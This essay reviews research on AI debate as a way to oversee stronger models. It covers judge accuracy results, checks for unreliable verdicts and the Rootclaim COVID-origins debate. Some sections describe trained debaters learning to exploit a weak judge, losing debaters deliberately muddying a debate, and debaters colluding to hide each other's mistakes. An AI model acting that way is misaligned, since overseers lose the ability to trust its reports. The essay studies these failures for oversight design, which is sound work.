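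In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o reached the correct verdict after about 70% of debates, similar to the human judges. Its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it the background and opinions of their human participants, so assigning a model a belief doesn't always make it resist persuasion.

### Judging the work of a stronger model

The models in these experiments chose between two answers that the experimenters had written. A laboratory using debate for training would more often need a judge to say whether a stronger model's own answer is correct, so that the laboratory can reward correct answers. Elasky and colleagues tested this kind of judging on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from coloured grids. Programs could check the answers, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

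The judge saw the proposed answer alone, the answer with its author's defense, or the answer with both that defense and the views of a critic who was free to agree or disagree. The author had chosen the answer it defended, so the second setup is a fairer kind of consultancy than one in which the adviser must argue for a false answer half the time.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves them all is 80% accurate, but her macro-F1 is 0.44.

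| Judge | Stronger model | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 0.157 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 0.140 |
| gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 0.014 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | −0.002 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, judges approved a share of wrong answers that was 7 to 10 percentage points lower after a debate than after a consultancy, and they rejected about as many right answers. Approving fewer wrong answers is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

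The judge also had to check what the critic said. In a review of the judges' correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the two sides had claimed. A patient may do the same if two confident specialists make her feel that the thinking has already been done.

A more capable judge started with a higher score and gained much less from debate. Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.66 when it saw only the answer and 0.83 after a debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced it with Qwen3.5-122B, the scores were 0.80 and 0.84. Giving the weaker judge simpler instructions improved its consultancy score, which cut debate's lead over consultancy from 0.140 to 0.073. So part of debate's apparent benefit may come from making up for poor instructions. Hearing two independent consultants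 was no better than hearing one for the Qwen3.5-35B judge and worse for Qwen3-4B.

### What the judge isn't allowed to see

Debate has helped most in experiments where the judge couldn't read the evidence. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about long passages that the debaters could read and the judge could not, and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of task with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

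A debate can help a judge much more when the judge can't read the passage. Suppose, with invented figures, that people are right 50% of the time without the passage and 85% of the time with it, and that a good debate brings either group to 88%. The debate then adds 38 points for the people who couldn't read the passage and three for those who could. Most of the 38 points come from learning what the passage contains, so the debate mainly makes up for the experimenters' decision to withhold it.

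Debaters in such experiments could also support their claims with quotations that the judge knew to be genuine. A liar could choose a misleading quotation but couldn't invent one, just as the debaters in the 2018 experiment couldn't fake a pixel. A judge who already has the text can find those quotations herself. Her remaining mistakes are likely to come from misunderstanding what she has read, and she may misunderstand the debate in the same way.

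Later work made the early results look less general. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included mathematics, programming and logic problems in which the judge could see everything. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on these problems was little better than having the judge answer directly. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Elasky and colleagues have since shown that debate can help when nothing is hidden from the judge, if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Their large gains and Kenton's small ones are hard to compare directly because the tasks and rules differ.

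Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to its debaters in ability to benefit, and the small open models too far below them. The human judges don't fit this pattern well, because they benefited even though they were presumably the furthest behind on these topics.

The patient resembles a judge without the passage because she can't interpret her own scans or read the medical literature as a specialist would, so she has a lot to learn from a debate. But unlike those judges, she has nobody to confirm that each quotation is genuine. The people in Carro and colleagues' study were in the same position, and they gained ten points, while the people in Khan's study gained 28. The two studies differ in other ways too, but ten points seems the better guide to what she should expect.

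### More skilful debaters

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Sceptics fear the opposite. The result is compatible with the finding that skilled persuaders can change people's views a lot when nobody answers them, because in a debate both sides improve. If the true answer has better quotations behind it, skill at finding quotations will help the debater defending it more than the opponent.

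Training debaters also seems to make judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found this when they trained models to debate copies of themselves in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. In *Research update* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so Khan's trend may not hold for much stronger systems. More skill helps the judge only while arguing for the truth is the best way to persuade her, and a skilled enough debater may find a better way.

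### More than one judge

If one judge is unreliable, several may do better. Suppose three judges each have a probability p of being right and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only about 43% of the time, because voting makes a group less accurate when its members are usually wrong. A debate that lifts judges from just below 50% to just above it therefore improves their majority vote more than it improves any one judge.

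Carro and colleagues' results fit this. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three, in which all three had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before reading the debate and in 62.5% afterwards. Giving more confident people's votes more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. They formed the groups after the experiment from people who had never voted together, so the result is a calculation about voting, not a test of a real jury.

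People who talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after a debate became more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A patient who discusses a debate with her family may likewise become more confident in her choice without being more likely to be right.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, argue that a dishonest debater would find a varied jury harder to exploit, because its members are less likely to share a weakness. The experiments with model judges give this some support. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted no more accurately than panels of three, presumably because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the judges were independent and each right 60% of the time, increasing the panel from three to seven should raise the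 majority's accuracy from 65% to 71%.

Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not improve panels made up of copies of one model. In three-member panels of copies, outvoted judges changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Whether the majority was right made little difference to these rates. Judges in the mixed panels were also given different invented backgrounds, such as religion and political party, so it isn't clear that the mixture of models was what helped.

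Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do worse when they were required to agree, with accuracy falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. But Carro and colleagues counted as wrong the 4% of panels that never agreed, which may account for much of the fall. For someone deciding whether to act, a panel that can't agree is less harmful than one that agrees on a wrong answer.

### The results together

| Study and judges | Before or without the debate | After the debate | Comparison condition |
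|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues: 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | Consultancy: 51.3% before, 48.8% after |
| Carro and colleagues: majority of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | None |
| Carro and colleagues: GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | None |
| Carro and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | Consultancy: 84.4% before, 76.6% after |
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | Consultancy: 63.4% before, 55.9% after |
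| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | Consultancy: 59.3% before, 64.3% after |
| Elasky and colleagues: Qwen3.5-35B (macro-F1) | 0.66 | 0.83 | Consultancy: 0.69 after |
| Elasky and colleagues: Qwen3.5-122B (macro-F1) | 0.80 | 0.84 | Consultancy: 0.81 after |
| Khan and colleagues: people without the text | 60% | 88% | None shown |
| Khan and colleagues: models without the text | 48% | 76% | None shown |

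People probably do end closer to the truth. Groups who read a debate moved closer to it on average, and their prior beliefs don't explain the change, because the experimenters measured those beliefs. But people who started with a false belief often kept it, and final accuracy was only 58% to 70% in the two studies without a hidden text. Whether a model ends closer to the truth depends on which model is judging and what information it already has.

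It is less clear that argument was the reason judges ended closer to the truth. Neither study of people included a group that simply answered twice, or one that read the evidence for both sides without a debate. People might learn as much from reading that evidence as from hearing it debated.

A larger experiment could settle this. It would use medical questions that experts have already answered but most people can't, and each judge would state a credence before and after. The experimenters would assign judges at random to one of five conditions:

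- answering again after a break;
- reading both sides' evidence with no argument;
- hearing one adviser who chooses which answer to defend;
- hearing one adviser who defends an assigned answer;
- hearing a debate.

Half the judges in each condition could also consult the original medical records and studies. If the arguments themselves help, judges who began on opposite sides should finish closer together, and nearer the truth, after the debate than after only reading the same evidence. The benefit of debate should shrink when judges can open the records if it comes mainly from revealing information they couldn't otherwise see.

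The experimenters would need about 390 people in each group they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy. Carro and colleagues had groups of 80 and 92. The people who start out wrong need a debate most, so each of the ten groups should include 390 of them and 390 who start out right, or about 7,800 people in all.

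## Can a judge tell which verdicts are unsafe to act on?

Suppose debates reach the right verdict for 80 of every 100 patients. If nobody can tell which verdicts are wrong, each patient who follows her verdict runs a 20% risk of acting on a mistake. If a check flagged 30 verdicts as doubtful, and 15 of the 20 mistakes were among them, the risk for the other 70 patients would be about 7%. People who disagree about when to act on a verdict disagree about whether such a check exists, as well as about whether debate brings judges closer to the truth. Shah hoped that judges would notice when a debate had been too short for its question, while sceptics expect a wrong verdict to feel the same to the judge as a right one.

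### Reversing the speaking order

Kovařík and Carey propose running a debate in both speaking orders and comparing the results. In feature debate, the last speaker has an advantage because nobody can answer him. Suppose the patient ends with a credence of 0.3 in the drugs when the operation's specialist speaks last, and 0.9 when the drugs' specialist does. The gap, δ, is 0.6, so the error in the worse order must be at least δ/2, or 0.3. It equals 0.3 only if the true answer is 0.6, halfway between the two credences. If the true answer can only be 0 or 1, the worse order is off by at least 0.7.

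Two answers that are 0.6 apart can't both be less than 0.3 from the truth, however well or badly the debaters argued. Because this bound depends only on the distance between the answers, it applies to any change that ought to make no difference, such as replacing the judge. In the model, if the debaters answer 0.3 and 0.9, whoever speaks last wins 0.6 points from the other. Tossing a coin for the order makes the contest fair, but the verdict still depends on the toss.

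For someone deciding whether to act, where the gap falls matters more than its size. A patient who needs to be 80% sure can ignore a gap between 85% and 95%, but not an equally wide one between 75% and 85%, which crosses her threshold.

She also can't run the test on herself, because she would remember the first debate during the second. She could have two friends each hear one order, but with only two, she couldn't tell whether a difference in their verdicts came from the order or from the friends themselves. The test is easier with a language model as judge, because each version can go to a fresh copy.

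A gap of zero doesn't show that a verdict is safe to act on. If a drug suits the patient only when more conditions hold than its defender has time to report, she can wrongly end up equally sure in both orders that it doesn't suit her. When the pieces of evidence simply add together, the order never matters, even if a short debate leaves out evidence that would reverse the verdict.

Keeping only the verdicts that stay the same when the order of the two sides is reversed makes a fairly good judge more accurate, but doesn't help with a judge that is usually wrong. Carro and colleagues' small judge models favoured the side that came first. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy was 68% in one order and 27% in the other. If both figures describe the same questions, reversing the order would change at least 41% of its verdicts, and the unchanged verdicts would still be wrong more often than right, because the two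 figures average less than 50%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 83% and 42%, so on the same assumption at least 71% of its unchanged verdicts would be right, compared with 62.5% of all its verdicts.

### What the unheard arguments could still change

The judge can also check how far her opinion could move if she kept listening. This works when each piece of evidence counts independently of the rest and each side uses its strongest evidence first, because then nothing a side has yet to say can be stronger than its latest argument. If that argument had strength s, and n of N rounds are over, the side can add at most (N − n)s before the end.

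Suppose that after six rounds of ten the patient's log-odds for the drugs are +4, a credence of 0.94. The operation's specialist has just used a result worth half a unit, so in the four remaining rounds he can take off at most 2 units. That would leave her at +2, or 0.80. Kovařík and Carey would stop a debate once the losing side can no longer move the judge past the midpoint between the two answers, so this one could end now. A patient with a threshold of 80% doesn't need the last four rounds either.

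The judge has learned only that the rest of the scheduled debate won't change her decision, and arguments that didn't fit into the schedule might still change it. If she knows that the question depends on at most K facts, then at most K − 2N of them remain unheard after N rounds. Kovařík and Carey show that her final log-odds can be off by at most (K − 2N)s, where s is now the larger of the two sides' latest strengths.

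Their formula can give a very loose bound. In the earlier example, with two results worth 2 units each for the drugs and twenty worth a quarter of a unit each for the operation, the patient's total is +3.5 after two rounds, with 18 results unheard. The formula allows an error of 36 units, which is too large to be useful. If she counts only what the operation's side could still add, the largest possible error is 18 × 0.25, or 4.5 units. That would lower her total to −1, a credence of one third, the same credence she would reach on the full evidence. This version of the check detects a bad verdict that reversing the order would miss.

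Whether a judge can tell which verdicts are unsafe to act on depends on conditions she can seldom confirm. She has to estimate each argument's strength correctly, and she rarely knows K. Arguments also interact. News that the main trial was fraudulent would cancel several earlier points, and in the odd-or-even question the last fact can reverse the answer. A specialist might also save his best point for the end to keep it fresh in her mind, although a rule that allows early stopping gives him a reason not to.

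### Letting the judge call a debate inconclusive

The judge's confidence is the simplest guide to which verdicts to set aside. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, accepting only judgements made with at least 85% confidence would cut the error rate from 39% to 25%, but would discard 72% of the verdicts. Setting verdicts aside is worthwhile only if the mistakes are concentrated among them.

Allowing inconclusive verdicts also gives a debater who expects to lose a reason to plead that the question is too hard to explain. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and an inconclusive debate 0. A debater with a 20% chance of winning expects −0.6 if he continues, so he would rather plead, as would anyone whose chance is below 50%. If the judge took half a point from a debater whose plea succeeded and gave it to the opponent, debaters would plead only when their chance of winning was below 25%.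 But a liar about to be caught and an honest specialist whose true case takes too long to explain may both be in that position, so the judge can't tell from the plea which of them she is listening to.

Losing debaters may also make a debate inconclusive on purpose. Kovařík and Carey point out that a losing Go player sometimes complicates the game to make the outcome less certain, and expect debaters to do the same.

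Penalizing both sides for an inconclusive debate discourages this but gives them a reason to collude, as does rewarding both whenever both answers seem good. Kovařík and Carey describe the resulting bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Similarly, two specialists at a clinic who both got a bonus whenever a patient was satisfied with both of them would have a reason to keep quiet about each other's mistakes. If debaters colluded this way, the judge would hear a calm, clear debate and see no reason to set it aside. One countermeasure is a second debate about whether the first was fair, though Kovařík and Carey warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

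### Mixing in questions with known answers

None of these checks gives the patient an error rate. To estimate one, someone could mix settled questions in with the unsettled ones and count how often the judge is wrong. If she is right on 45 of 50, the estimated error rate is 10%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 22%. The debaters mustn't be able to recognise the test questions, or they could be honest only on those.

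The method finds systematic weaknesses that the other checks miss. A judge who always believes the most recent study will give the same verdict whichever side speaks first and feel confident each time, but she will fail any test question where that study is wrong.

It is much less clear that the error rate carries over to questions nobody can check. Even among questions with known answers, judges' accuracy and calibration after debates have varied a good deal. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an early experiment in which debate made judges better calibrated, with the caution that it covered one domain. It also reports that Khan's human judges were at least not overconfident. The judges of COVID-19 claims and of unfamiliar science were overconfident. An error rate measured with one set of debaters also may not hold for better ones. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger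 debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than earlier studies had reported.

Testing debate on settled questions probably also makes it look better than it is, because somebody has already found an argument good enough to settle them, and the honest debater can use it. On an unsettled question, such an argument may not exist. The best substitutes are questions that are open during the debate but will soon be answered, such as what a medical trial due to report next year will find.

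### The Rootclaim debate

In one real debate, the stakes were high, the judges were well qualified and nobody could look up the answer. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' rule to disputed questions, and offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. One conclusion was that the virus behind COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a physics student and programmer with no debating experience, took the bet and argued for zoonosis, meaning that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people.

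*Practically-A-Book Review* (Alexander, 2024) describes the format. The two sides agreed on two judges, Will van Treuren, with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate lasted about 15 hours over three sessions, which covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to combine the evidence. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the genetics session. The judges and debaters could ask questions. The judges gave separate verdicts and could have declared a draw, but both decided for Miller.

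Having an opponent clearly improved the facts presented. Wilf's side cited a Mr Chen, who had no link to the Wuhan seafood market and had reportedly fallen ill on 8 December 2019, before the first known market case. Miller replied that Chen had gone to hospital that day about his teeth and caught the virus there on the 16th. Wilf answered that Miller's account rested on an anonymous interview, and that whoever infected Chen also had no known link to the market. A reader who heard only Wilf's side would have accepted that Chen fell ill on 8 December.

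The judges put little weight on their own arithmetic. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the considerations that had persuaded him and then added a calculation, though he doubted that this was an appropriate way to estimate the answer. Van Treuren, who wrote 10,000 words, reasoned informally, did the calculation separately, and was relieved when the two results agreed. He thought Bayesian methods make reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective.

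Much of the dispute was about how strongly the early cluster of cases at the market favoured zoonosis. About one in 10,000 of Wuhan's people worked there, so Miller put the chance that a laboratory leak would first show up at the market at one in 10,000. Wilf objected that Miller had to compare this number with the chance that a natural outbreak would first show up there, which Wilf put below 3%. He also argued that people are likely to notice any outbreak at a large, busy seafood market, so the chance after a leak was at least 1%.

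| Assumption | After a leak | After a natural outbreak | Likelihood ratio for zoonosis | Credence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural outbreaks always appear at the market | 0.01% | 100% | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Wilf's limit for natural outbreaks | 0.01% | 3% | 300 | 99.7% |
| Wilf's limits for both | 1% | 3% | 3 | 75% |

Two people can agree on every fact about the market and still disagree widely about what those facts prove. According to Alexander, six calculations by the debaters, the judges, Daniel Filan and himself differed by up to 23 orders of magnitude. The calculations of the four people who weren't debaters differed by up to a factor of 50. All four leaned strongly towards zoonosis, so this difference didn't change their conclusion, but on a closer question a factor of 16 would turn 80% in favour into 80% against.

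Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that his caution had counted against him. Rootclaim avoids extreme odds to allow for mistakes in its own reasoning. Wilf gave odds of only about 20 to 1 for one genetic feature that he thought pointed to a laboratory, although he said he could have argued for a million to one. A judge who set that 20 against Miller's 10,000 and took both at face value would favour zoonosis by 500 to 1. Wilf believed that the judges, unable to decide between the two sides' figures, had in effect averaged them. The judges deny that their verdicts depended on the calculations alone. Miller also showed a slide that multiplied some twenty improbabilities into a tiny number, which Alexander accepted in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* was entirely a joke at Rootclaim's expense.

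Wilf's point about caution is sound, but it is hard to know how far to take it. Alexander notes that if someone refuses to put the chance of any mishap below 1%, and can think of 100 mishaps that would each stop the sun rising, they must conclude that it has only about a 37% chance of rising tomorrow.

Wilf also described a check that any judge can use. If a claim is true, the chance of finding evidence that favours its rival by 10,000 to 1 is at most one in 10,000, so a judge who finds overwhelming evidence on both sides has probably misjudged some of it. Alexander lowered some of his figures for this reason, but added that a person who looks at fifty features of a virus should expect to find a one-in-fifty coincidence.

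Wilf also complained that Miller debated extraordinarily well. Miller seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for each objection. Wilf said in his closing argument that his opponent probably knew more about the virus's origins than anyone in the world. He still thought that Miller had won the small disputes but that the larger picture favoured a leak. Nobody had Miller argue the other side, which would have tested how much his skill mattered. Wilf offered a rematch in writing, so that memory and quick thinking would count for less, but Miller declined.

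Observers' views changed a lot. Alexander went from about 50% to 90% in favour of zoonosis. A prediction market on the winner started at 70% for the laboratory side and moved towards Miller as the videos came out, although some of the later movement may have reflected hints in the debaters' behaviour. One online commenter went from 70% confidence in a leak to between 1% and 5% after watching only parts of the debate. Nobody has a record of how often debates like this one are right, but the verdict alone would justify the commenter's shift only if they were right about 98% of the time, and Alexander's only if they were right 90% of the time.

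Wilf moved the other way, and Rootclaim's updated analysis gave a lab leak an even higher probability than before. In his reply to Alexander, *COVID origins debate* (2024), he regretted that Alexander seemed not to have had time to understand it fully. Weissman also disputes the Bayesian case for a market origin in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*.

The two matching verdicts are weaker support than they look. Before the debate, Miller estimated a 20% chance that any one judge would decide against him, and so a 4% chance that both would. The 4% estimate holds only if the judges' mistakes are independent, but both judges watched the same debaters. A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, provides better support. They studied the question in depth and put zoonosis at 75%, though their estimate may not be independent of the debate, which they listed among the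 ten sources they found especially interesting. The verdict may well be right, but the debate gave its judges no way to measure their own reliability, and an observer who needed to be 99% sure had no good reason to be that confident.

### Overconfident users and the standard of evidence

A judge who learns that a verdict has passed some check may rely on it too much. Shah, who co-wrote Kenton and colleagues' 2024 paper on weak judges, argued with a critic about a larger version of this problem in online comments on the paper. The critic feared that research on debate would fix the failures people can see and leave deeper ones in place. Careful, well-informed developers would then think AI systems were much safer than they were, and might deploy them too soon or stop pressing for stronger measures. The critic called this risk compensation, after the idea that people take more risks when they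 feel protected.

Shah replied that the argument proves too much, since people who worked on safety in most fields gave little thought to risk compensation and still made things safer, as with seat belts in cars. He agreed that safety work could backfire in this way, but thought the effect too small to change which research people should do. He distinguished risk compensation from opportunity cost, the chance that a weak measure reduces support for a stronger one. He considered that link very weak, and put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research, the strongest measure they discussed, below 5%.

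The critic answered that cars are a poor comparison. Engineers learn from crashes and correct their estimates, whereas some AI failures might leave nobody able to correct anything. People also usually assume that whoever can build a thing understands it, but developers can build AI systems without understanding them.

They also disagreed about what should count as evidence. The critic argued that a field which ignores vague or speculative arguments will make fewer wild errors but concentrate on the dangers it already understands, and so underestimate the rest. Shah found this a strange worry about a field that rests almost entirely on speculative, conceptual arguments. He added that comparisons with other fields are often a poor guide to the future, but that reasoning from first principles is often worse.

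The critic never showed that the effect is large, and the argument would count against nearly any partial safeguard, so Shah has the stronger case on whether to do the research. But the critic is more persuasive about what the research should measure, because higher accuracy on a benchmark doesn't tell a user when debate will fail or whether she would notice. Suppose debates are wrong 20% of the time, and a check removes half the wrong verdicts and none of the right ones. The error rate among the verdicts that pass falls to 11%. This helps a patient who needs to be 85% sure before choosing tablets, since she can now act on the verdict. But a patient who should be 99% sure before agreeing to an operation is harmed if she agrees because she hears that her verdict "passed".

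### An experiment on the checks themselves

Medical trials due to report within a year would make a good test. Judges would hear debates about the results before anyone knew them. The experimenters would decide in advance what a verdict needs to pass: it must be the same in both speaking orders, unheard arguments must be unlikely to reverse it, and the judge must not have asked to call the debate inconclusive. They would also use settled questions to predict the error rate, then check that prediction when the trials report.

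If 59 verdicts passed and all proved correct, the experimenters could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 passing verdicts is wrong. If half the verdicts passed, the experimenters would need about 120 debates to get 59 passing verdicts, and more debates if any passing verdict proved wrong. Sceptics would be right if passing verdicts were no more accurate than the others. If passing verdicts were more accurate than the others, but less accurate than predicted from the settled questions, the checks would be useful but the predicted error rate would be too low to rely on.

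In a second round, the experimenters would pay debaters for getting false answers past the checks, since a check that works on debaters who have never heard of it may fail once they know the rules. They would also give some judges real decisions in which mistakes would do different amounts of harm, and tell them which verdicts had passed the checks. The critic would be right to worry if those judges took risks that the measured error rate didn't justify.
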